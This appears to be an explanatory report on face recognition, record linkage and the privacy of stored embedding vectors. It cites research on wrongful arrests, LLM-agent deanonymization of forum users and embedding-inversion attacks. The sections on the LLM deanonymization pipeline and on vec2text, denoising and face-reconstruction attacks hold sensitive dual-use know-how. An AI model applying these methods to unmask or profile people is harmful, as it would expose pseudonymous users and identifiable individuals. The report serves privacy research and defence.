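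ICE also plans to give a similar app to local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies, according to an internal document (Cox, 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Some local police already had access that June, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026). A leaked list of ICE's tools, apparently from 2024, shows a more cautious approach to Clearview. It describes access as "given out under specific circumstances" but doesn't explain what those are (Cushing and Masnick, *Clearview stories*).

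### Wrongful arrests

In 2023 Porcha Woodruff sued Detroit and one of its police officers over a false arrest (Cappelletti 2023, *'It's deeply concerning'*). Face recognition software had matched a picture of a carjacking suspect with a mugshot of Woodruff taken eight years earlier. She was eight months pregnant when police arrested her. Hers was the sixth known allegation of this kind in the US and the third in Detroit, according to Biometric Update's *Black woman matched by facial recognition alleges police misconduct in lawsuit*. All six people were Black. By January 2025 The Washington Post had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests.

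The real number of cases is probably higher, because police don't always tell defendants that a face search led to them. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because the number of searches is also uncertain. Clearview claimed a million police searches by 2023, but Techdirt's *Clearview Clears 30 Billion Scraped Images* notes that the police have not confirmed this. Clearview's figure also leaves out the many searches that use other galleries, such as a police force's own mugshots.

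Software is only part of the cause. In a lawsuit over another of these arrests, Randal Quran Reid accuses a Louisiana detective of seeking a warrant based on a face match alone, after someone used a stolen credit card to buy two purses for more than 8,000 dollars (Fortune (2023) reports the claim). In Woodruff's case, the victim also picked her picture from a photo line-up, but this was not independent confirmation. The software had already chosen her because she looked like the suspect, and a witness could easily see the same resemblance. Evidence unrelated to appearance, such as phone records or an alibi, would be better confirmation.

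The software may also make more errors for some groups than for others. NIST found in 2019 that many algorithms produced more false positives for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, often by a factor of 10 to 100 in one-to-one comparisons. Newer software can do better, and IDEMIA Public Security reports that NIST's latest results put its software in the top tier for fairness on false positives. But not all police forces use the newest software, and a gallery of mugshots over-represents whichever groups the police arrest most.

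### Stalking and leaked photographs

False matches can lead to wrongful arrests, but correct matches can also do harm by helping stalkers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes an account of a woman whose wedding announcement and home address were found through a face search. PimEyes' director replied that the company shouldn't be blamed for what users of the forum 4chan do with its search engine, any more than Google or a carmaker should be for misuse of their products.

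The comparison with Google is weak because a stalker has to know someone's name to look them up by name, and a face search removes that protection. PimEyes could also check that users are searching for their own face, which would stop much of the abuse without ending the service it says it offers. Still, the evidence of stalking consists of individual cases, with no reliable count, and victims may never learn how a stalker found them.

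Search services can also leak what their users upload. In August 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding 9,042,977 image files from ClarityCheck, a US company that lets people look up phone numbers, vehicles and photographs. TechRadar's *Over 9 million facial recognition images leaked in major breach* puts the total at 450.2 GB and describes folders named "faces" and "profiles", with pictures of adults, teenagers and children. *9 millions de photos exposées* (Bada, 2026) reports that the storage had no password and that its address was in the website's code. ClarityCheck closed it quickly after Fowler got in touch. Nobody knows how long it was open, but there was no sign that anyone had sold or misused the pictures.

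The reports mention only images, not templates, but a thief could compute the templates with a free model. At an assumed 100 faces a second, this would take about a day, and the result would fit in 19 GB. The gallery would be far smaller than PimEyes' and would mostly lack names, unless they appear in the screenshots among the files. The leak is sensitive because users had apparently uploaded the pictures to check on someone, so many of the people shown may never have used ClarityCheck or known that it had their photograph.

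### Crimes solved and victims identified

The strongest argument for face search comes from investigations of child sexual abuse, where police often have a picture and no other lead. In 2019 a US agent had images of a man abusing a girl and asked for a Clearview search. It found the man in the background of someone else's photograph from a fitness trade show, which led investigators to Andres Rafael Viola in Las Vegas. A court sentenced him to 35 years in prison. A mugshot gallery would have helped only if police had already arrested him, so this case depended on the breadth of Clearview's gallery, which is also what makes it intrusive.

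Larger numbers are harder to interpret. In a three-week operation in 2023, US Homeland Security investigators made 311 probable identifications of unknown child abuse victims. They used face recognition along with other methods, so the total doesn't show how many victims they would have missed without it. New York's police reported 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019 and 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. A possible match is only a lead, and the figures don't show how many led to the right person.

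Face search can also clear people. Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man, was charged with vehicular homicide after a crash in which he said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used Clearview to identify a passer-by who had pulled him from the car. The witness confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors then dropped the charge.

Other uses have less evidence behind them. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs sought six accounts for missing-person investigations in 2026, after already using Clearview for months. This shows that investigators want the tool, but not that it has found anyone. Journalists use PimEyes to identify people in investigations, and people can use it to find pictures of themselves posted without permission.

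The individual successes are real, but police and vendors choose which ones to publicise, and lawsuits reveal only some of the failures. A fair test would follow every search an agency makes, record whether each lead was right, and compare the results with similar cases investigated without face search. It would also compare galleries, because searching arrest photographs might solve many of the same crimes without collecting billions of pictures of people who aren't suspected of a crime.

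## Linking scattered records to one person

Most records about a person don't include a face. A pharmacy has a name and a date of birth, a tax office has an identity number, and an online forum may have only a username and ten years of comments. Each record may reveal little, but together they can show who wrote the comments and what medicines that person takes. Statisticians have spent decades working out which records belong to the same person, a task they call record linkage. They have done this mostly for censuses and medical research, by comparing structured fields such as surnames and postcodes, but language models can now link records using ordinary writing.

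### How fields add up to a match

Two statisticians in Canada, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, set out the standard method in 1969. It gives each field, such as the postcode, two probabilities:

m = the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to one person

u = the chance that it agrees if they belong to different people

The value of m is usually below 1 because people move house and clerks make typing errors. Agreement on the field multiplies the odds that the records match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally well below 1.

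Say a researcher has a hospital record without a name, and a register of a million people that lists the patient once. Before the researcher compares the records, the odds that a particular entry is the patient's are about 1 to a million. The table shows how these odds change if the entry has the same postcode and date of birth as the hospital record.

| Evidence | m | u | Multiplier (m/u) | Odds of a match |
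|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| Same postcode | 0.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 | 1 to 111 |
| Same date of birth | 0.95 | 1 in 25,000 | 23,750 | 214 to 1 |

Odds of 214 to 1 mean a probability of 99.5%, far higher than either field gives on its own. If the date of birth agreed but the postcode didn't, the odds would be only about 1 to 420, and the researcher would need more evidence, such as a surname. Fellegi and Sunter's method uses two thresholds. Software accepts pairs above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a person checks the rest.

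Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if the fields are independent, meaning that two strangers who share a postcode are no more likely than others to share a birth date. In real records, the fields often aren't independent. Twins who live together, for example, always match on both. If the postcode covers student housing where everyone was born within the same four years, two residents have about a 1 in 1,461 chance of sharing a birth date. The final odds then fall to about 12 to 1, and roughly 7% of such matches would be wrong.

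In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the postcode, gender and date of birth of the governor of Massachusetts to find his medical data (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025, *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*). Many databases that leave out names still include these three fields.

### What happens in a larger pool

The odds depend heavily on the size of the pool. If the register listed 100 million people and m and u stayed the same, the odds in the example would be about 2 to 1 instead of 214 to 1. Researchers usually test identification methods on small groups, so they need a way to predict how well a method would work on a whole country.

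Rocher and colleagues provide one. They measure correctness, the share of people whom a method identifies correctly when everyone is in the pool:

correctness = (1/n) × (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

Here n is the number of people in the pool, and each s is the number of people who share one person's details, including that person. If four out of five people have identical details and the fifth is unique, correctness is (4 × 1/4 + 1)/5, or 40%. The scaling law predicts how correctness falls as the pool grows. It has one parameter for how much the details vary between people and another for how common rare combinations are. Researchers can estimate both from small tests.

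The share of people a method identifies can fall suddenly as the pool grows. In one example, a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. The scaling law predicts 21% in a pool of 10,000, whereas extending the trend in a straight line would give 61%.

The face-recognition and writing-style methods that Rocher and colleagues compared do about equally well among 100 people. Recognising authors by their style soon fails above 100 to 1,000 people, while face recognition declines slowly. Their scaling law predicts that one photograph would be enough to identify 62% of the world's population if everyone were in the gallery, but that number is very uncertain. When the researchers predicted results for pools ten times larger than their tests, the typical error for machine-learning methods was about 10 percentage points. For pools a thousand times larger, it was 23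 points, and the world's population is more than a thousand times larger than the million faces they tested.

### What language models add

Besides their style, people reveal details in their writing such as their employer, their city or an unusual hobby. A skilled investigator can often work out a name from these details in a few hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave this task to language-model agents that could search the web.

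Researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model removed names, links and usernames from a summary of each person's posts, and an agent then tried to identify the person. It correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for the rest, so 90% of its answers were correct. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification.

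These users had never hidden who they were, and the researchers acknowledge that the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The agent did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit, identifying 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. The researchers also tried it on real redacted data, a set of interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The agent named 11 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged nine of those names to be right, but they had no answer key to check against.

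Web search makes it hard to tell how much of the work the language model does, so Lermen and colleagues also built a pipeline with separate stages. It starts with 987 LinkedIn profiles and searches about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the one belonging to each person, again without direct identifiers.

In the extract stage, a language model turns each user's posts into a short biography. In the search stage, an embedding model turns the biographies into vectors, and software finds the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile. In the reason stage, a cheap language model picks the most likely match among the 100, or none, and a stronger model checks its choice. The calibrate stage drops every match whose confidence score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer links, but a larger share of them are correct.

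The table shows recall, the share of the 987 people whom each method linked to the right account. The older method compares lists of attributes, such as employers and programming languages. It adapts a method that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
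| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search and reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, embedding search alone links about 43 people correctly. Adding reasoning raises the number to about 445, or 45.1% recall, with only four or five wrong links. Elsewhere the paper gives 33.0% for what seems to be the same test, which would still be almost eight times the recall of search alone. The stronger model, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, and its recall rose from 36.0% to 45.1% when it had more time to reason, so newer models would probably find more people.

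### Three data sets and their biases

To test a linking method, researchers need pairs of accounts they know belong to the same person, and people who hide their identity well don't supply any. Lermen and colleagues worked around this in two ways that both make the task easier than it would be in real life.

The Hacker News users had published the link themselves, so they may have written more openly than someone with a secret to keep. Removing their names afterwards doesn't change how openly they wrote.

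For the other two data sets, the researchers divided single Reddit accounts in half and tried to match the halves. One data set consists of 9,781 people who discussed films both in Reddit's main film community and in a smaller one, such as a community for horror fans. Starting from film reviews, the method linked 8.5% of them at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%. Results depended heavily on how much people had written. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% for those with ten or more films in common.

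The last data set splits each account by time and leaves out a year in the middle, as if someone had abandoned one account and later opened another. The pipeline had to match 5,000 earlier halves to 10,000 later ones. It linked 67.3% at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99% precision. These users had all posted at least 200 comments over three years or more. The two halves of an account also naturally resemble each other, whereas someone who keeps a secret account may deliberately write about other subjects there.

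The researchers accept that recall may be lower for real pseudonymous accounts, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply, because a careful method has no reason to guess more often on an average profile than on the ones they tested. This is plausible, though their tests can't confirm it. Even if they are right, the share of links that are correct also depends on how many of the people have an account to find.

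### When there may be no match

In the main tests, every person had a match somewhere in the pool. A stalker who looks for a victim's secret account doesn't know whether there is one. Lermen and colleagues therefore give a formula for precision that takes this into account. In simplified notation:

precision = pR / (pR + pW + (1 − p)F)

Here p is the share of people who have a match, R is recall, W is the share of people with a match whom the method links to the wrong account, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it still proposes one.

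When R is 45%, W is 0.5% and F is 1%, precision is about 99% if everyone has a match. It falls to 31% if only one person in 100 does (p = 1%), although the method hasn't changed. A low p has the same effect as low starting odds of a match in Fellegi and Sunter's method.

An attacker can raise the threshold to make up for this, but will then find fewer people. Using the Reddit accounts split by time, the paper estimates that the method would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The test was too small to confirm this. To keep 90% precision, the method could wrongly propose a match for at most about one in a million people who have none, and the test included only about 5,000 such people. Even if the method made no errors on them, its true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, and then only about 1.5% of its links would be right.

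The effect of pool size is better established, at least within the range that the researchers measured. Between 1,000 and 89,000 Hacker News accounts, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2% with reasoning, and from 47.6% to 26.6% with search alone. The researchers drew a straight line through their results:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(pool size)

The line gives about 45% for a million accounts and 27% for 100 million. But Rocher and colleagues tested this kind of straight-line forecast and found that it can be far off. Their measure isn't quite the same, since it requires an answer in every case, but the forecast for 100 million accounts is still little more than a guess.

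### Is the model or the index the problem?

By the removal test, the language model provides most of an attacker's ability to link records to a person. An attacker with the records and an embedding index but no reasoning model finds about a tenth as many people at 99% precision as one who also has the model. An attacker who has the model but loses the index can rebuild it by collecting the public posts again. In face search, the gallery provides most of the ability, because it is much harder to get than the model.

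The reasoning model still needs the index to narrow the candidates. In the test on Reddit accounts split by time, the 15 candidates that the model considered included the right account in about 80% of cases. In the other 20%, the model couldn't have found the right account however well it reasoned. But an index of 89,000 short biographies costs little to make.

The model is also hard to guard. Several companies sell models that can link records to one person, and each request looks like ordinary summarising or ranking, so Lermen and colleagues doubt that the companies could reliably block such requests. They suggest that websites limit how fast programs can collect posts and restrict bulk exports. Those measures protect the raw records, but only for posts that nobody has copied yet.

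### Saved links

Once someone saves a file of links between usernames and names, the risk moves from the model to that index. Anyone with the file can look up a username and read the name beside it, without the model, any skill, or the posts that revealed the person's identity. The link remains in the file even if the person deletes those posts.

A saved link can also look more certain than it is, because the pipeline gives each match a confidence score but a file may keep only the name. Errors add up when someone combines several links into a profile. If each of five links has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%. If each has a 99% chance, that figure rises to 95%.

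InquiryIQ, the Clearview prototype mentioned earlier, would assemble such profiles for the police. WIRED reported on the tool in September 2026. Clearview's login page sent parts of the tool's code to visitors' browsers before they logged in, according to *Оруэлл о таком даже не подозревал* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of the findings. The code shows how Clearview meant the tool to work, but not how well it works.

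An investigator starts with a face search and selects the results that seem right. They can also enter details such as age, sex, race and hair colour. InquiryIQ then searches the web, opens pages and runs face recognition on the pictures it finds. It organises the results in what Clearview calls a Candidate Graph, a network of possible identities and the connections between them. The graph can include addresses, phone numbers, employers, aliases, social media accounts, arrests and associates.

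Clearview told WIRED that no police officer has used InquiryIQ and that it isn't preparing to release the current version. It describes the tool as an "analyst assistant" that would save investigators repetitive work and could leave a clearer record of how they found something, according to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*. A clearer record would be useful, because a manual search through dozens of websites often leaves no trace that a defence lawyer could examine. But Clearview would have to log every query and page, and the police would have to hand over the logs.

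The interface shows a warning that accounts and arrest records may be wrong, and a prompt for officers to confirm that they have checked a result independently before they add it to a profile. That check may be harder than it sounds, because if the first face match is a lookalike, InquiryIQ may find five more pictures of the lookalike, along with that person's real employer and address. The profile would be consistent and its facts true, but they would describe the wrong person. The extra pictures aren't independent evidence, and neither was the photo line-up in Porcha Woodruff's case. Matching sex and hair colour doesn't help much, since half of all strangers have the same sex as the suspect and a lookalike probably has similar hair.

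Privacy experts have a broader worry that applies even if the tool makes no mistakes. Police have always been able to read public websites, but this took so long that they did it for only a few people. Antipov estimates that InquiryIQ could cut days or weeks of work to minutes.

### Joining US federal databases

Governments rarely need AI to link their own records. US tax, benefit and immigration files often include a Social Security number, which is very likely to match when two records belong to the same person and very unlikely to match otherwise, so that one field is usually enough to link them. These files stayed separate mostly because different agencies held them and laws limited sharing.

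On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It required agencies to share unclassified records with each other and give officials chosen by the president full access to them. It also called for data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated aims are to cut duplication and make fraud and overpayments easier to detect. These aims are sensible, since an agency may keep paying a pension to someone who has died if only another agency knows about the death.

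In *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Schwartz and Trujillo (2026) describe three waves of consolidation. It began with DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, continued with agencies passing data to ICE, and then extended to attempts to remove people from state voter rolls. They consider all three waves unlawful and warn that people may avoid claiming benefits or joining protests if the government can use any record against them.

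ICE can also use commercial data. The leaked list of its tools, which Cushing and Masnick discuss, includes location data from smartphones. This data may come without names, but it is easy to link to a person. According to research that Lermen and colleagues cite, four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. An agency that knows where somebody lives and works already has some of the information it needs to pick out that person's records.

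The dispute over voter rolls concerns SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system originally used to check the immigration status of people who apply for benefits. In 2025 the department connected it to Social Security records and let states check voters in bulk. The League of Women Voters and its Louisiana and Virginia branches sued over the linking of the databases. On 22 June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration had acted unlawfully in creating the centralised database, according to WCBI's *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* (2026). On 8 September the administration asked the Supreme Court to let it use the system to review voter rolls before the November midterm elections, as CBS News' *Trump administration asks Supreme Court to allow use of database* reports.

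Even an accurate system could flag mostly citizens, because very few registered voters are likely to be noncitizens. If, hypothetically, one voter in 10,000 is not a citizen and the system wrongly flags one citizen in 1,000, then among a million voters it will flag at most 100 noncitizens and about 1,000 citizens. Such errors can happen even when every link is correct. Someone who got a Social Security number as an immigrant and later became a citizen may still be listed as a noncitizen in old records. A state that removes flagged voters without checking further would take away that person's vote.

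## What stored vectors reveal and how they can be protected

Anyone who steals a list of names and addresses can read it. A list of vectors looks like meaningless numbers, so some organisations keep only the vectors, or send only the vectors to an outside host, and assume that nobody can turn them back into text or faces. Elaasar and Lopes describe this as a common assumption among the people who build search systems. It is wrong for short texts and for faces. It is closer to the truth for long documents and for ordinary pictures. (Whether the law counts vectors as personal data is a separate question for a later section.)

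### Recovering text from a vector

The best-known attack on text vectors is vec2text, which John Morris and three colleagues published in 2023. The attacker needs some stolen vectors and a way to run new text through the embedding model that made them. If the model is commercial, an ordinary customer account provides that access.

The attacker reconstructs a text from its stolen vector by making a guess and repeatedly correcting it. A language model trained on millions of texts and their vectors produces the first guess from the stolen vector. The attacker embeds that guess, and a second language model uses the guess, both vectors and the difference between them to write a better one. These steps repeat until the two vectors stop getting closer. For example, if the original was "Dr Lee moved my biopsy to Friday" and the first guess is "Dr Lee changed my appointment to Friday", the vectors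 will be close but not the same. The second model has learned from many examples what kind of rewording reduces such a difference. The method works because very few short texts have almost identical vectors.

At its best, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens (about 24 words) long. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the test with the published attack and recovered 94%. The attack's first guess was never exactly right. With 50 rounds of correction it recovered 59% of the texts exactly, and it reached 94% only when the software worked on several candidate texts at once.

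That was close to a best case for the attacker, because the texts were exactly the length the attack had been trained on. With texts of about 81 tokens and an older OpenAI embedding model, Seputis and Langerak recovered only 8% exactly. But the guesses for those longer texts still scored 84 out of 100 for word overlap, and a reader can learn what a message is about without seeing every word. Seputis and Langerak also tested the attack on passwords from a real leak, which it had not been trained on. It recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. An employee who pastes a password into a company wiki may therefore expose it through the wiki's search index.

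In 2026, Elaasar and Lopes ran the attack on the OpenAI and Mistral models mentioned earlier and on GTR, an older model that anyone can download. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and allowed at most five rounds of correction. The table shows how many texts the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization.

| Type of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR |
|---|---|---|---|
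| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Reworded instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts behind the 47.4% figure were prompts that people might type into a chatbot, not medical records. They were chosen because they contained words such as "doctor" or "vaccine". Many such prompts follow a pattern like "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can partly complete without any vector. The study didn't measure how well the attack would guess without a vector, so it is unclear how much of the 47.4% came from the vectors. It also didn't separately count names or numbers, which often matter most.

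However, five rounds is a short search. The attack recovered 94% of texts from GTR vectors in the replication but at most 15% here. The texts and the training differed, but part of the gap probably comes from the shorter search. An attacker who ran more rounds would likely recover more texts from the OpenAI model's vectors too, and could afford to try. Training the attack on that model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, which would cost around $300 at an assumed $1 per card per hour.

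Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about medical records in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*. They attacked vectors of real clinical notes from MIMIC-III, a research collection of hospital records, and correctly predicted 88% of the words that gave a patient's sex, 83% of symptoms, 70% of diseases and 58% of ages. The figure for diseases is more worrying than the one for sex, which is easy to guess. They mostly used the GTR embedding model because the vec2text attack works well on it, and other models may leak less.

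All of these attacks need the embedding model that produced the vectors. Rubab and colleagues' rotation, described earlier, avoids this requirement for faces, but the attacker first needs embeddings of the same people from both models. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents a method for text, vec2vec, that needs no such pairs. It takes two unrelated sets of vectors, one from each model, and trains a network to map both into a shared space where vectors for the same text nearly coincide. In one test, vec2vec translated vectors into GTR's format, and the correct counterpart ranked first among 8,192 candidates 99% of the time. Without translation, the correct counterpart's average rank was about 4,169, no better than chance.

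A thief could use this to convert vectors from an unfamiliar model into a format that an existing attack works on. The test texts came from the same collection as the training texts, so vectors of specialised material such as legal files would probably be harder to convert. Still, an operator can't rely on keeping the name of its embedding model secret to protect its vectors.

### Reconstructing faces

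Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, turned face embeddings back into portraits. They used a public image generator that draws a person from one face model's embeddings, and trained a small network to convert other models' embeddings into the form the generator accepts. An attacker must be able to run photographs through the model that produced the embeddings, but doesn't need to know how it works inside. Each portrait takes under three seconds.

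The test used templates of 1,000 people who were not in the training data. The portraits reconstructed from these templates were checked with four other face recognition systems, each with a threshold that lets 1% of strangers pass. On average, 67.6% to 84.4% of the portraits passed as the right person, depending on which of six systems had made the template. Four of the six were designed to protect privacy, but they disguise the picture before the model processes it, which does little to protect the resulting template.

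A 1% false-match threshold would produce about 10,000 false matches per search in a gallery of a million people, so the result doesn't show that a reconstructed portrait could be matched to the right person in a large gallery. Results also varied with the system used to judge the portraits, with one accepting at least 95% of them and another 45% to 68%. When the templates came from small photographs of 112 by 112 pixels, the average fell to 63%. Even so, a thief who had only templates could generate usable likenesses and upload them to a service such as PimEyes to look for names, although Han and colleagues didn't test this.

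Vectors from general image models reveal much less about faces than vectors from face recognition models do. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, tried four kinds of reconstruction attack. The reconstructions passed as the right person 67% to 100% of the time against face recognition models, but at most a few percent of the time against four general models that companies use to find copied or similar pictures. The researchers work for Persona, which sells identity checks and benefits if customers regard vectors from general models as harmless. But their test for a successful reconstruction was lenient, which makes the low figures more convincing.

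General vectors still contain some information about identity. With a threshold that wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 10,000, vectors from CLIP, a popular general model, matched 16% to 20% of pairs of photographs of the same person in one collection. A face model matched about 94%. George and colleagues then removed the directions in which people's average vectors differ most. This reduced CLIP's match rate to between 12% and 15% on that collection and below 3% on another, with almost no loss in its ability to classify pictures. A company that only wants to spot reused documents can therefore avoid much of the risk by not using a face model, but a face search service can't do this.

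### Adding noise

The simplest defence for text is to add a small random number to every number in a vector before storing the vector. Researchers usually draw these random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation, σ, of 0.01. Seputis and Langerak confirmed that search still works well at this noise level and vec2text mostly fails.

The attack fails because its corrections start to follow the noise. If the attacker's test embeddings come from the same noisy service, both vectors in each comparison contain noise. For vectors of 768 numbers, the noise in their difference has a typical length of √2 × 0.01 × √768, or about 0.39. As the guess gets closer to the real text, the useful part of the difference shrinks while the noise stays about the same size.

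Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, built an attack that removes much of the noise first. Normally, a programmer would train a denoiser on pairs of noisy and clean vectors, but they assumed that the attacker never sees a clean one. They used a formula from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which gives the denoiser's average error from noisy vectors alone:

average error = average of [ |h(y) − y|² + 2σ²S − dσ² ]

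Here y is a noisy vector, h(y) is the denoiser's output, d is how many numbers the vector has, and S measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. For example, a denoiser that does nothing returns its input unchanged, so the first term is 0, S equals d, and the error is dσ², which is exactly the noise left in. Training searches for a denoiser with a lower error. The attacker needs to know σ, but can estimate it to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times and measuring how much the results vary.

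Wang and colleagues measured success with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. Vec2text scored 62.5 on GTR vectors without noise and 19.2 with noise, even after the researchers retrained it on noisy vectors. The denoising attack scored 48.8, which is 78% of the unprotected score, and it reached 72% of the unprotected score on a second embedding model. Doubling the noise to 0.02 lowered the attack's GTR score only to 39.7. A thief may have an easier task, because anyone who can run the embedding model without noise can produce as many clean and noisy pairs as they like.

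An operator can add much more noise, but this makes the search results worse. Tsai and colleagues tested this on a collection of finance questions and answers. They set the amount of noise with a privacy budget, ε, where a lower value means more noise.

| Privacy budget (ε) | Sensitive words recovered | Search quality (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77% | 33.6 |
| 20 | 56% | 32.2 |
| 10 | 35% | 21.7 |
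| 5 | 13% | 10.6 |

Cutting the leak to 13% reduces search quality by about two-thirds. Tsai and colleagues propose adding most of the noise to the numbers that carry a chosen kind of information, such as diseases. In the clinical notes, this reduced the share of diseases recovered from 70% to 18%, while spreading the noise evenly reduced it to 23%. The gain is modest, and the operator has to decide in advance what is sensitive. The study came out six months before the denoising attack, so its figures may be too optimistic.

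Rounding is another easy option. Seputis and Langerak rounded each number to fit into one byte, as Faiss can do to save space. On a collection of debating arguments, the attack's BLEU score fell from 59.1 to 19.0 and search quality stayed the same. But they used an attack that had been trained on unrounded vectors. Noise looked similarly effective until somebody designed an attack for it, so rounding may protect less than this result suggests. It is worth doing mainly because it saves space and did not reduce search quality in this test.

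### Storing questions instead of documents

In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead give the host vectors of questions that a document could answer, and never a vector of the document itself. A language model writes the questions, and software sorts them into ten groups by meaning and picks one from each. The host stores the vectors of these ten "shadow queries" in random order. When a user's question resembles a shadow query, the operator looks up which document that query belongs to.

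With shadow queries, an attacker who inverts a stored vector recovers a question instead of the document. Averaged over ten collections, the word overlap between the recovered text and the real document was 91 out of 100 with no defence, 40 with added noise and 27 with shadow queries. The overlap with shadow queries rose to 34 when the attacker knew about the defence and tried to combine several questions about one document. The overlap with added noise would presumably be higher than 40 against a denoising attack.

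A single question, such as "When does Anna Berg start chemotherapy?", can reveal most of what a thief would want to know. In the experiment, between 48% and 80% of a document's words appeared somewhere in its ten questions, depending on the collection, so the protection depends on nobody being able to regroup the questions. The index also becomes ten times larger, and a language model has to process every document. In most collections the search worked about as well as before, but on the debating arguments the share of searches that found the right document fell from 66% to 55%. The researchers cut every document to 32 tokens in these main tests, but they report that the method also worked on documents of varying length.

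### Protected face templates

Noise suits text search, where a slightly wrong ranking does little harm. Engineers who protect face templates usually aim for something stricter. ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric information, includes three aims that matter here:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can work back from the stored template to the original face or embedding.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can tell that templates in two databases belong to the same person.
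- **Renewability:** the operator can cancel a leaked template and issue a new, different one from the same face.

An ordinary face template lacks irreversibility, unlinkability and renewability. Han and colleagues could turn one into a portrait, two databases that use the same model hold similar templates for the same person, and a new photograph produces nearly the same numbers as the old one. Renewability would allow a leaked template to be replaced, which matters because people can't change their faces.

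PolyProtect is a method that aims for all three. It gives each person a secret key, made up of five coefficients (c) and five exponents (e), and combines every five numbers of the embedding (v) into one:

p = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

This is hard to undo because different numbers can give the same result. Take a version with two numbers instead of five, where the coefficients are 10 and −20 and the exponents are 2 and 1. The numbers 0.5 and 0.2 give 10 × 0.25 − 20 × 0.2 = −1.5, as do 0.3 and 0.12 and infinitely many other pairs. If a template leaks, the operator chooses a new key and gets a completely different template from the same face.

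In theory, then, nobody can recover the original embedding with certainty, but an attacker needs only something close to it. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, tested an attacker who knows the method and has stolen both the protected template and the keys. The attacker uses standard software to search for an embedding whose protected version points in nearly the same direction as the stolen template. With random keys and the setting the researchers recommend, 98% to 100% of the embeddings found this way were close enough to pass as the right person at a false match rate of 0.1%.

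One proposed remedy is to attack each template in advance and discard any key that fails. This cut the attack's success rate to between 0.4% and 4.4%, but it also made the system less accurate. At the same false match rate, the system wrongly rejected 0.1% to 1.1% of genuine matches with random keys and 0.9% to 8.5% with the selected keys. The worst results came from infrared pictures of drivers. Finding a good key took 26 to 30 minutes per person, so a gallery of a million people would need about 50 to 60 years of computing, though an operator could spread that across many machines.

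The templates were fairly hard to link. On a scale from 0 (nobody can link two templates) to 1 (anybody can), the selected keys scored between 0.23 and 0.26.

Han and colleagues also attacked PolyProtect by training their network on protected templates. One lenient system accepted 50% of the resulting portraits, but the other three accepted only 6% to 15%. Another protection method, MLP-Hash, did much worse, and the systems accepted 55% to 82% of the portraits. In the MLP-Hash test everyone shared the same key, although the method is designed to give each person their own.

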